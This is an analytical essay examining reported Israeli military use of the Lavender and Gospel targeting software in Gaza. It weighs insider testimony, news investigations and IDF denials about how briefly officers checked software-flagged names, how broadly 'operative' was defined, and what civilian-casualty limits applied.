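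The test probably also overstates the software's accuracy. The military knows about some fighters because they showed up in phone records, and software that reads phone records will find them easily. Fighters who stay off the phone would be rarer on the list of known members and harder for the software to find. The true share found would then be lower than 56 per cent, and the precision would also be lower.

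Analysts can fill the gap by researching a random sample of the flagged names with separate evidence and recording what they find. Rejections are especially valuable because they supply the confirmed non-targets that the software otherwise lacks. But the Israeli military had not been collecting them, according to Brumfiel's account of JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), which retired senior American officers wrote for an institute that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States. The assessment found that the Gospel therefore had plenty of data on what counted as a target but none on what analysts had rejected, and that this had biased the system's training.

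This criticism is more credible because it comes from a friendly source. It concerns the Gospel, and Yoav's software may have handled feedback differently. The institute's vice president, Blaise Misztal, told NPR in December 2023 that he hoped the military had since fixed the problem. If so, the military has a record of what its analysts rejected and could calculate the rejection rate missing from its public statements.

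### Was this Lavender, and is Lavender a database?

None of the Israeli reports of the talk mentions Lavender, and Israel Defense describes Yoav's software as a new system that joined the Gospel and another tool, the Alchemist. But reports on both Yoav's software and Lavender involve Unit 8200, whose staff set Lavender's criteria, according to insiders Elliott cites. The Jerusalem Post reports, from people familiar with Lavender, that developers built it in 2020, before the operation Yoav described. The same people say that it scores each person's likelihood of being a militant, so it could rank people as Yoav's software did. Human Rights Watch treats Yoav's software as either Lavender or something closely related. That seems about right, though a large intelligence unit could easily have several programs that rank people, and no public evidence rules out the possibility that Yoav's was a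 different one.

The identification matters less for the IDF's broader denial that it uses artificial intelligence to predict who is a terrorist, because that denial covers all its software. Fourteen months before the denial, the head of an AI centre had described a tool that his unit was "operating today" and that found dangerous people by ranking them. The IDF may have stopped using the tool before it issued the denial, or it may hold that ranking suspects for an officer is not prediction. Without some such explanation, the denial is hard to believe.

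"Database" is a better-chosen word, because it can be accurate and still leave the main question open. A database stores records and returns them on request, such as a list of the phones that called a certain number last week. A ranking model calculates something that no record yet contains, such as which people most resemble ten given men. One product can do both, by calculating a score for each person and saving it beside his name and phone number. An analyst who then looked him up would be using a database in the ordinary sense. Elliott reads the IDF's description in roughly this way.

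The IDF says Lavender's job is cross-referencing, which can also easily turn into ranking. If an analyst asks for everyone who appears alongside a known militant in at least three intelligence sources, the software counts the sources for each person and returns those with three or more. That count is a crude score with a threshold.

Whether Lavender records human judgements depends on how people are added to it. If software adds everyone whose score passes a cut-off, rather than analysts entering each man after researching him, the database holds a model's guesses, whatever the IDF calls it. In its article, the IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects data points "relating to operatives in terror organizations", but doesn't explain who or what decides that a data point relates to an operative.

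## Insider testimony on how analysts checked the software's suggestions

Whether Lavender stores human judgements or a model's guesses would matter much less if somebody had researched each man before the military bombed him. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists, nearly always anonymously, how they checked the names the software suggested. They say checks on junior militants shrank during the first weeks of the war, until some officers only had to confirm that the target was a man. Their accounts differ on how long a check took and which rules applied when, and one of the best-known details comes from a single person.

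### Who spoke, and to whom

Abraham interviewed seven people for his November 2023 report on the Gospel, including members of military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. Several were talking about earlier wars. He also used Palestinian testimony, casualty data and IDF statements, which can show what the military bombed but not how an analyst had checked the target beforehand.

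The six officers in the Lavender report all had first-hand experience of using AI to find people to kill. Abraham identifies some of them by letter, A. to E., and calls others only "one source", so readers often cannot tell how many of the six support a statement. He most often quotes B., a senior officer who joined up immediately after 7 October and worked in a target operation room. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *‘The machine did it coldly’*, reported the same accounts in the Guardian on the day his article appeared, without adding new witnesses.

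*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) draws on the Washington Post's own interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and on documents the newspaper obtained. Dwoskin's sources include former senior commanders, who mostly discuss the years before the war, and a soldier who said he had seen the military use AI to cut corners. Some of them may also have spoken to Abraham. Even so, the best outside support for his account comes from her article and from the New York Times report that some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation.

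*NAZA* has by far the most witnesses. Its directors filmed 24 soldiers and altered their faces and voices. They told the film trade paper Screen Daily that they had checked every allegation "multiple times with multiple individuals". This method is reassuring, but viewers still can't tell which claims come from several people and which from only one.

### What an officer did with a name from Lavender

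In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the military marked only a few dozen senior militants for killing in their homes. In a process they called "incrimination", officers cross-checked the evidence that each man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, found his address and phone number, and worked out when he was at home. After 7 October the military decided it could target every member of the armed wing, whatever his rank. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. According to four of the sources, Lavender at one stage listed about 37,000 people.

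At first Lavender only assisted analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that nine in ten were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. After that, the sources said, officers had to treat a listing more or less as an order, and they were not required to find out why a man had a high rating or to look at the raw intelligence about him. In its reply to Abraham, the IDF called its software "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". By the insiders' account, this was a fair description of Lavender until the military approved the wholesale use of its lists.

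The officer's one remaining check was to make sure the target was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list probably meant that the software had made a mistake. B. checked by listening to the target's voice because it was quick. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and got through dozens a day. If the voice was a man's, he had permission to bomb, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men on the lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home.

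Checking dozens of names at 20 seconds each takes little time. Sixty would take 20 minutes, so B. must have spent most of his shift on something else. The military may have had time for longer checks. Dwoskin reports that its target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If half of them had only read files for eight hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 15 days. That is a long time in a war, and those soldiers had other work, but it is not an unreasonable amount of time.

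The officers say the checks were short partly because junior militants were a low priority. One source who defended relying on Lavender told Abraham that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time, and that for junior militants the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. recalled superiors shouting at his team to bring more targets. Another source said that one day, on his own initiative, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of strikes had dropped. Even at 20 seconds a name, checking them all would have taken him nearly seven hours.

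Abraham attributes to "sources", in the plural, the claims that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence and that they checked only whether a target was male, but B. is the only source he quotes by letter on either. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of how long he spent on each target, and it isn't certain which officer. Abraham attributes to B. both that remark and another about trusting a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. In the Guardian's story, as Ednews relayed it, the remark about 20 seconds comes from "another Lavender user". The discrepancy may be only an editing slip, but either way commentators should not treat one officer's estimate as the military's average.

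### From two pieces of human intelligence to one

Dwoskin reports rules that Abraham does not mention. Three people said that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources before putting any target in the target bank. Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. Under a rule specific to Lavender, analysts needed two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate a prediction. Two people told her that the military reduced this to one at the start of the war.

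"Human-derived" might mean a report from an informant, or anything a human analyst had established without the software. Either way, the rule required evidence beyond Lavender's prediction, even after the reduction. The rule would be weaker if analysts could count a report that had already gone into the man's score. For example, Dwoskin's sources say that a mention in Hamas files could raise a score, and an analyst who then cited the same mention as evidence would be counting it twice.

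The invented informant from earlier illustrates how much a second piece of evidence might help. If analysts rely on that one informant, about 8 in every 100 men they confirm are not fighters. If they require two such informants whose mistakes are unrelated, the figure falls to about 1 in 100, but they confirm only 38 of the 60 fighters instead of 48. If they require none, it is 40 in 100. The share of men wrongly confirmed therefore rises far more when analysts drop from one informant to none than when they drop from two to one.

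One of Dwoskin's informants made the same distinction. This person said that the military had halved the intelligence work at the beginning of the war, which was acceptable in wartime, but had then "sometimes cut all the work". The informant also said that at times the only corroboration the military required was that the target was male. The soldier who had seen corners cut told her that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza Division had in some cases attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

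| What the witnesses describe | Abraham, April 2024 | Dwoskin, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to look at the raw intelligence | "Sources", number not given | Not reported |
| Male-only check | "Sources", number not given | One person, "at certain times" |
| Time spent on each target | About 20 seconds, from one officer | Three minutes to five hours, for the Gospel and Lavender together |
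| Cut from two pieces of human intelligence to one | Not reported | Two people |
| No corroboration at all | Not reported | One soldier, about some cases in the Gaza Division |

The reported checking times conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different work. Dwoskin's range covers analysts vetting recommendations at the target centre, whereas B. worked in an operation room and was describing checks on junior militants at one stage of the war. A senior commander's file could easily take five hours.

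The rules also fit together as a sequence. Analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence before the war and one from its outset. About two weeks later, they needed only a man's voice if the target was a junior militant. This would match B.'s recollection that officers at first checked whether the software had got confused. But no witness has described the whole sequence, and Abraham's sources describe a sweeping approval for the whole military, while Dwoskin's sources and the New York Times describe lapses in some places and at some times. More newsrooms have reported the more limited version. It is still serious, because officers in the affected units would have been ordering strikes on men whom nobody had checked.

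Dwoskin's informants also describe a more elaborate check. The soldier said the military obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the men were still active members. An accurate match shows that the man in the house is the man in the database, so if the database is wrong about him, the match only helps the military find him.

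Senior commanders may not have been able to make up for a cursory check by an analyst. In the unit's ordinary reporting, an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official was not sure that the people who wrote the reports knew either.

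### The routine and the three conditions

The routine that Abraham's sources describe meets all three conditions for an independent check (separate evidence, the checker's own judgement and the power to reject) on one point, whether the target is male. The officer hears a voice, decides for himself whether it is a man's, and drops the name if it is not.

How many mistakes this check catches depends on who the wrongly listed people are. Suppose 20 of every 100 names are wrong. If those 20 were adults picked at random, about ten would be women, and dropping them would leave 80 fighters among 90 names, or 89 per cent. But software that looks for people who resemble fighters will mostly list men by mistake. If only two of the 20 are women, the check leaves 80 fighters among 98 names, or 82 per cent, barely above the original 80 per cent.

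The officers' examples are mostly of this second kind. They told Abraham that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, and residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The check could catch a phone given to his wife.

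Checking the raw intelligence would probably have exposed many of these errors. An officer who read the reports on a man with a common name might notice that the militant of that name lived in another town. Listening to a few calls would often show that a teenager now had the phone. These checks take little time, so the waiver is hard to defend even on grounds of speed.

B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The military had asked officers to accept the software's classification of whether a man was a militant, so they had no reason to judge this themselves. Another source said that even if you did not know that the machine was right about a particular man, you knew that "statistically it's fine". There is a reasonable argument for this, since doctors also rely on laboratory tests that others have validated and don't repeat them for each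 patient. If the staff who checked the sample of several hundred used separate evidence, they did independently validate the list as a whole. But a sample shows roughly how many names are wrong without showing which ones, and a doctor who gets a surprising result can order another test.

None of the officers Abraham quotes describes rejecting a man's name, after the approval took effect, because he turned out not to be a militant. They do describe strikes that did not go ahead because too many civilians would have died. C. said officers then moved on to the next target, with another 36,000 waiting.

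In previous wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike on a person whether it had killed him and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the military abolished this procedure for the junior militants whom Lavender had marked, to save time. Officers often did not know whether the target had even been at home. One source said he had understood a man to be in his house at 8 p.m., but by the time the air force bombed it at 3 a.m., the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building.

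### After the first weeks

The sources place this early in the war but disagree about how long it lasted. E. said that the military bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save munitions. That is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks in. Another source said that officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems a few weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The male-only check may have governed a few days of strikes if E. is right but many more if the other source is, a difference that could easily amount to thousands of homes.

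The sources told Abraham that by April 2024 the military was no longer producing junior targets in bulk to bomb at home. They attributed this partly to American pressure. Most homes were also already in ruins or damaged, and almost everyone had fled, so records of who lived where were not much use. None of these reasons involved checking names more carefully, and the sources didn't say whether the military ever restored the duty to look at the raw intelligence. Dwoskin doesn't report whether the requirement for human intelligence went back up to two pieces.

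### Checks on buildings

There is much less testimony about the Gospel. Abraham quotes two people on how analysts checked its suggestions. A former intelligence officer said that a human eye went over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who had worked in the Targeting Directorate said that staff prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist, and had no time to look into any target deeply because superiors judged them by how many they produced. Neither says how long staff spent on each building or what was on the checklist, and neither describes a waiver like the one for Lavender. The former officer seems to be explaining how the system works in general, and Abraham doesn't say whether the officer had used it in this war.

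Dwoskin reports that an analyst vetted the Gospel's recommendations and that a senior officer added those that passed to the target bank. This is close to the IDF's description, and it implies that some recommendations were rejected, though she does not say how many.

Some of these suggestions are easy to test. One program compares years of satellite images to find tiny changes in farmland that might mean a buried rocket launcher, and an analyst can look at the same field and disagree. A former military leader said the program cut a week's work to 30 minutes. According to Abraham's sources, the Gospel also recommends strikes on homes where suspected militants live. These suggestions are harder to test, because an analyst can check the address but there is usually no military activity to find.

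A source who had taken part in earlier offensives said the military asked staff to look for high-rises with "half a floor" that they could attribute to Hamas. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so. Another source insisted that the military never hits a high-rise without something it can define as a military target. All three accounts can be true. An analyst could search honestly, use good separate evidence and find a real Hamas office every time, but if almost any tower would pass, even a careful check would rule out almost none.

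### What *NAZA* adds

Most of what *NAZA* reveals had already appeared in the Guardian, +972 Magazine or Local Call, according to the review in Screen Daily (2026). This is true of its interviewees' remarks about software. Kabas (2026), in *I saw the documentary the Israeli government doesn’t want you to see*, quotes one who said it was better for AI to decide who lives and dies than someone whose friend Hamas had killed the week before. B. told Abraham almost the same thing in 2024 and may well be the same person. Another interviewee called the job "the perfect task for machine learning". Both remarks help to explain why officers were comfortable with a brief check, but neither describes such a check.

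The film includes a figure that the earlier reports lack. According to Screen Daily, a "15% error rate" counted as acceptable, and the officers describe a military more interested in the quantity of targets than in accuracy. Screen Daily doesn't say what counted as an error. The figure could refer to men who were not militants, to the wrong houses, or to targets who were out when the bomb fell, all of which the interviewees or Abraham's earlier sources mention. It therefore can't be used to confirm or correct the nine-in-ten figure from the 2023 sample. Abraham told the paper that the error rate was not the issue, because the military had knowingly killed most of the civilians who died.

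The interviewees say more about checking whether people were at home. The directors recount in +972 Magazine that one officer said he had cleared strikes in hundreds of cases when he knew a family was going about its life, with a television on or a baby crying. Another listened in on two young sisters to learn when their father, a suspected militant, would be at home. The strike killed both girls and the rest of the family, and the officer found out afterwards that the father had not been there. These officers had live evidence from inside the house, far more than B. had in his 20 seconds, and used it to decide when to strike. Listening for the father's return could not establish whether he was a militant.

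## Insider testimony on who could be targeted and with what expected civilian deaths

With a week to research the father, the officer who listened for his return might have learned that he had left Hamas's armed wing two years earlier, or that he was a policeman who had never fought Israeli soldiers. Whether either fact should have stopped the strike depends on whom the military counted as a militant, which more research into the man would not answer. If that definition is broad enough, checking names more carefully will change few approvals.

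In a hypothetical list of 100 men, 70 are fighters, 15 are police officers or rescue workers in Gaza's civil defence service, and 15 have no link to Hamas. An analyst checks each man using separate evidence and makes no mistakes. The analyst rejects 30 names if only fighters count as targets, but 15 if anyone who works for the Hamas government also counts. In both cases, the analyst can honestly report having verified every name.

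Insiders say that after 7 October 2023 the military loosened its standard for who counted as an operative, the IDF's word for a member of an armed wing. They say it also raised the limit on how many civilians a strike on an operative could be expected to kill.

### Who counted as an operative

Abraham's sources said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. B., the senior officer who described the 20-second check, said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, his team attacked "at a lower threshold".

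B. said that the figure of 37,000 people was the peak, and that the number changed constantly depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". The figure is therefore the length of the list at one setting, not an estimate of how many militants Gaza had or a count of the people Israel bombed. The IDF denied to Abraham that any such kill list existed.

The bar could move in two ways, which B. treats as one, and they affect an analyst's check differently. A lower cut-off lets in men about whom the evidence is weaker, but an analyst with separate evidence can still find out which of them are not fighters. A broader definition of an operative lets in men who are not fighters, and research will only confirm that they fit the definition. B. said that the military at times used a broader definition, and that the software then flagged police officers and civil defence staff, who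 helped the Hamas government but didn't really endanger soldiers.

The definition may also have affected Lavender's training. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained it told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants, and he said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He worried most that, because rescue workers communicate much as other civilians do, software trained on their phone records would tend to flag civilians who had nothing to do with Hamas.

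He was in a good position to know, but he is only one witness, and Abraham does not report how many such workers the data included. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, repeated the claim for Fortune but noted that the magazine could not verify the sources' accounts. If Lavender is only a database, as the IDF maintains, it needed no training data and the claim is wrong.

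Other sources described uncertainty about who counted as a Hamas operative. One asked whether the term covered someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left the group. Another said that Lavender marked some minors because, although operatives are normally over 17, "that was not a condition". An analyst who learned that a man had left Hamas would need a rule for whether to drop him as a target, and none of these sources describes one.

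The categories also seem to have widened as the war went on. In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand people into the programs that tracked targets to their homes: members of the Nukhba (Hamas's elite force), its anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. An analyst can check these categories against evidence of what a man did or which unit he served in. Later the officers added everyone Lavender had marked, and a Lavender score was the only thing those people were certain to have in common.

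The targeting of junior fighters is much better documented. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers familiar with them. A senior officer told them that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat, which comes close to an official confirmation.

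The change was not necessarily unlawful. A., one of Abraham's most critical witnesses, agreed that international law clearly permits killing any Hamas soldier. But Kingsley also reports that the military's definition of a target covered lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and that one intelligence unit looked specifically for civilians who provided financial services to militants. Recorded calls and lists of payments might be strong evidence against a money changer without showing that he was a fighter. According to the IDF's published summary of its procedure, he could be targeted only if he belonged to an organised armed group or took a direct part in hostilities. The IDF might argue that a man who moves money for the armed wing belongs to it.

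The standard of proof varied too. Some officers told the New York Times that they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his own role in Hamas's military wing. That standard would exclude nearly all policemen and rescue workers, and many fighters who were careful on the phone. Other units accepted a listing in Lavender as proof, a far lower standard that the IDF says would breach its protocols.

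In *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, Eichner (2026) quotes a reserve colonel who says that the standards for verifying a target are highly stringent and that the military rejects a target if there is uncertainty. Nobody could apply that rule literally to tens of thousands of junior militants, and the colonel may have had more important targets in mind. In its 1 October 2026 rebuttal of *NAZA*, quoted by Ben Kimon, the IDF said that its binding directives "explicitly, comprehensively and clearly" distinguish military operatives from uninvolved civilians. This statement leaves unclear where the military draws the line. For example, a fireman employed by the Hamas government is not a military operative, but some officers might not have considered him uninvolved either.

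### How many civilian deaths the military would accept

Once officers no longer had to research junior militants, the civilian count became the main check that could still stop a strike on one. C. told Abraham that the "only question" was whether the expected civilian harm allowed an attack on the building. The number of strikes this stopped depended on how many civilian deaths were permitted. Suppose that of 100 homes, 30 contain up to five civilians, 55 contain six to 20, and 15 contain more than 20. If the count were accurate, raising the limit from five to 20 would reduce the number of strikes stopped from 70 to 15.

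A low limit on expected civilian deaths also protects men whom the software has listed by mistake, since they are about as likely as fighters to have their families at home. It does not identify these men, but it would have saved many of them. B. said that when his limit fell to five, his team could not bomb a house if the whole family was there.

| Who reports it | Strike on a junior militant | Strike on a senior commander | The IDF's reply |
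|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham's sources, April 2024 | Up to 15 or 20 civilians, and five for a time | More than 100 on several occasions, about 300 in one case | Officers assess each target individually |
| Kingsley, December 2024 | Up to 20 from 7 October 2023, and above 10 only with special permission from 5 November | More than 100 on a few occasions, with approval from senior generals or political leaders | The rules changed, but the military's methods remained lawful |
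| An interviewee in *NAZA*, as the IDF describes the claim, 2026 | 20 | 200 | Directives never gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number |

The limit of 20 is the best supported of these numbers. Abraham heard it from an intelligence officer, Kingsley found it in a military order, and an interviewee gave the same figure in the film, though the film's witnesses may overlap with Abraham's. Kingsley also reports that Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, allowing no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20, and that the highest became the standard on 7 October. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely 10 or more.

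B.'s account only partly matches this scale. Five is one of the levels but 15 is not, and the New York Times does not mention a drop to five in the second week and a later rise. A., who also worked in a target operation room, remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. Perhaps B.'s unit had its own limits, or he misremembered. B. also said that in the first week officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage", which is hard to reconcile with any limit.

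The allowances for commanders look different because they seem to come from separate decisions. One source told Abraham that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October 2023. B. said that he and his colleagues knew that bombing a battalion commander on 2 December would kill more than 100 civilians. Four officers told the New York Times that senior generals, or sometimes politicians, had to approve strikes on this scale. If so, the IDF's denial that it authorised strikes automatically would be accurate for these.

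The sources said the same limit on expected civilian deaths applied to every junior militant, whatever his rank, importance or age, with no case-by-case weighing. A fixed limit also doesn't vary with how certain the identification is. If one man on the list has a score of 95 and another is barely above a cut-off that officers lowered that morning, the military can expect to gain less from bombing the second man's house, because it is more likely to contain no fighter. Officers who weighed each strike would accept fewer civilian deaths for him, but a flat limit of 20 treats both houses the same.

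The IDF told Abraham that it examines each target individually and assesses each attack's military advantage and expected civilian harm. If officers did this, uncertainty about a man's identity should have counted against attacking him.

### The claim about 500 civilians

The most widely reported number in *NAZA*, 500, is also the least supported. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that an anonymous interviewee describes a map on a screen that showed how many people a strike on a building could harm, and says, "There was approval for 500". On 14 September the IDF called this "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza expected to kill 500 civilians or anything near that number. Eichner's colonel also rejected the claim, though he had not seen the film.

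The IDF added that nobody had credibly alleged a strike with nearly that many deaths. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because commanders can cancel an approved strike, or it can kill far fewer people than they expected. But the main denial is unusually specific because it covers planning as well as approval, so one authentic planning document could disprove it. According to i24NEWS, the IDF also complained that the film's accounts of strikes include no targets, dates or locations, which leaves outsiders nothing to check.

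The New York Times reported that on the night of 8 October 2023 the military high command issued an order allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and that it removed the limit two days later. A sincere witness who had heard of that order might later have misremembered it as approval for a single strike. This is a guess, and the matching number may be a coincidence.

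The limit of 20 for junior militants does not depend on this interviewee and would stand even if he had invented the figure of 500. It would therefore be a mistake to "judge the rest accordingly", as the IDF invited readers to do in its post about the claim.

### A threshold or a permission

In September 2026, a military official gave i24NEWS a different explanation for the film's fixed numbers. The official, who had not seen the full film, said the interviewee had probably mistaken a threshold, above which a higher command must authorise a strike, for permission to kill that many civilians. The Jerusalem Post reported the same month that when the IDF sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, it never intends approval to be automatic. In both explanations the military used numbers, and the disagreement is about what officers had to do when a strike's expected civilian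 deaths fell below the set number.

Two invented orders show the difference:

- **Threshold:** "A colonel may decide on strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians. A general decides on any others."
- **Permission:** "In a strike on a junior operative, up to 20 civilian deaths are acceptable."

Suppose a junior militant is at home with 12 relatives. The threshold order lets the colonel decide, but he still has to ask whether killing 12 civilians is excessive for one low-ranking fighter, and whether a drone could hit the man on the road tomorrow. That gives him a reason to open the man's file, because the answer depends on how important the man is and how good the evidence against him is. Under the permission order, someone has already answered for every junior militant, and the colonel only has to check that 12 is less than 20.

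If 25 relatives are in the house, the threshold order sends the case to the general, who may approve the strike, while the permission order, read literally, forbids it. A threshold therefore requires more thought about strikes below the number but allows more deaths above it.

Thresholds of this kind are ordinary, which supports the official's explanation. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, told a defence magazine that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from normal procedure and needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The threshold for a low-level commander was typically zero. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, points out that Western militaries routinely estimate civilian harm. He cites a reserve officer who helped develop the Israeli process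 and says its purpose was to reduce casualties by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the strike.

But how much a threshold protects civilians depends on how high it is. If it is zero, a senior commander must decide on every strike expected to kill a civilian, whereas if it is 20, a mid-ranking officer can bomb most family homes on his own authority. So even if the official's explanation is correct, it would leave the decision with officers who were under pressure to find more targets.

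Most of the limits the New York Times reports appear to be thresholds above which officers needed special permission. The order of 7 October gave mid-ranking officers "the authority" to risk 20 civilian deaths. From 5 November they needed special permission to risk more than 10 in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024 they needed it for nearly all deadly strikes, except those on the most senior commanders. A. similarly told Abraham that officers could risk 20 deaths "even without special permission".

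Yet A. also said that superiors told officers directly that they were allowed to kill junior militants "along with many civilians", and that proportionality did not exist in practice. D., another of Abraham's sources, recalled a calculation of how many deaths were acceptable for a brigade commander and for a battalion commander. A number that rises with the target's rank already includes a judgement of the military value of killing him, so an officer who takes it as the answer does not weigh that value against the expected civilian deaths. This is not decisive, since Gersten's figures also rose with rank, to 30 for Osama bin Laden.

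Officers can also treat a threshold as permission. Military officials told the New York Times that the daily limit of 500 was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, the US military academy, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to fill. Similarly, a colonel who can approve up to 20 deaths, and whose superiors want more targets, might never refuse a strike that falls below that number.

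The text of the order would still settle a good deal, and a reader would need to look for four things:

1. Whether the number limits what an officer of a certain rank may decide, or states how many deaths are acceptable for a certain kind of target.
2. Whether the officer has to record a reason for each strike below the number, including the military advantage he expects from it.
3. Whether the order tells him to refuse a strike below the number if the harm would be excessive.
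4. Whether a strike above the number can go ahead if a higher commander approves it.

The IDF said that "binding IDF directives" had never granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. This denial does not rule out a high threshold for civilian deaths. An order that let a colonel approve up to 20 deaths if he judged them proportionate would not be automatic, and a spoken instruction might not count as a binding directive.

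The New York Times paraphrased the order of 7 October and did not print its wording. The IDF complains that *NAZA* cites no military directives. According to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*, a Hebrew-language report from 1 October 2026, the Guardian answered that the investigation rests on classified documents and more than 100 sources. If one of those documents is an order containing these numbers, publishing the relevant paragraph would do more to settle the argument than further interviews. The published text would not rule out everything A. described, because superiors could have set a lawful threshold in writing and told officers orally to treat it as permission.

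## Whether the witnesses could see the later checks

The IDF's main objection to *NAZA* in the autumn of 2026 was that an intelligence officer who remembers a limit of 20 civilians may never have seen what a commander did with it. The objection applies to identity checks too. The interviewees are anonymous, so viewers cannot confirm that they served in the military. If they did serve, the IDF says, they worked at the start of a process that continues for several stages after an analyst passes on a name. If so, a witness could be honest about spending a few seconds on each man and still be wrong to think that nobody looked at him again.

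On 24 September 2026 a military official described the whole process to i24NEWS.

| Stage | Who carries it out | What they do, according to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Analysts | Gather intelligence from various sources and cross-reference it |
| Intelligence verification | A separate intelligence officer | Verifies the material and decides whether to designate a target |
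| Operational planning | Military staff outside intelligence | Choose the munitions, the timing and the desired effect |
| Legal review | Independent military legal advisers | Assess legality, impose conditions or return the plan for further planning |
| Command decision | Operational commanders | Weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, then approve, restrict or reject the strike |
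| Real-time assessment | Not specified | Check further surveillance or intelligence before the strike, which may lead to changes or cancellation |
| Post-strike review | A unit separate from all the others | Assesses the outcome and reports on it |

The official said that every interviewee had worked in intelligence analysis and had no access to later stages. An analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume that the air force bombed the building on that basis, the official explained, but planners might since have narrowed the target, changed the weapon or the timing, or received newer evacuation data. This is a good reason to be cautious about intelligence officers' accounts of the deaths expected in a particular strike, though none of those changes would affect whether the man in the building was a fighter.

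### Following one mistake through the stages

B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to someone else. In a hypothetical case, the software lists a civilian mechanic because he has spent a month using the old phone of his brother, who is a fighter.

An analyst could discover this at the start by comparing the phone's recent calls with an older recording of the brother. The insiders say the military stopped requiring this kind of work for junior militants.

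Verification offers the best chance after that, because a second person looks at the intelligence and can refuse to designate the man. An officer who listens to recent calls and hears someone discussing gearboxes would clear the mechanic, but one who reads only a summary attributing the phone to a known operative would send his name forward. Neither the official nor the IDF, in its article, said how much of the intelligence this officer reads or whether any of it must be new.

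The insiders' main complaint would be much weaker if verifying officers did listen to the calls of every junior militant in October and November 2023, but the workload makes that doubtful. Suppose five analysts each passed 50 names a day to one verifying officer. At ten minutes a name, the officer would need almost 42 hours to check one day's names. The military would have needed nearly as many verifying officers as analysts, and the analysts would probably have noticed a good share of their names coming back.

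Some witnesses may also have done the verification themselves. B., a senior officer who called himself a "stamp of approval", sounds more like the verifying officer the official described than like an analyst.

The planners come next. They might save the mechanic's neighbours by choosing a smaller bomb, but nothing in the official's account suggests that they question who he is.

The lawyers are harder to judge. Whether a man is a lawful target is a legal question, so a lawyer is entitled to ask how the military knows that he is a fighter. They may have had time to ask. Zlochin says that the military deployed around 100 lawyers within hours of the 7 October attacks to review proposed strikes. NPR reported a little over 300 targets a day for the first ten weeks, which would be about three a day for each lawyer. (This assumes that all of them stayed on the task and that every strike went to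 a lawyer, which Cox, the former military lawyer, thinks impossible in a large war.) How much they could question also depends on what the file told them. A lawyer could find a great deal to question in "listed by Lavender, male voice heard" but nothing in "Hamas operative". The official also said that lawyers can return a plan for further planning, which would send it to the planners and not to the people who identified the man.

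The official said of the commander that "Analysts don't sit at his table." This explains why an analyst might not know what the commander decided, but it also means that the commander can't ask the analyst on the spot how sure he is. Dwoskin's sources said that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who doesn't know that has little reason to doubt one name more than another.

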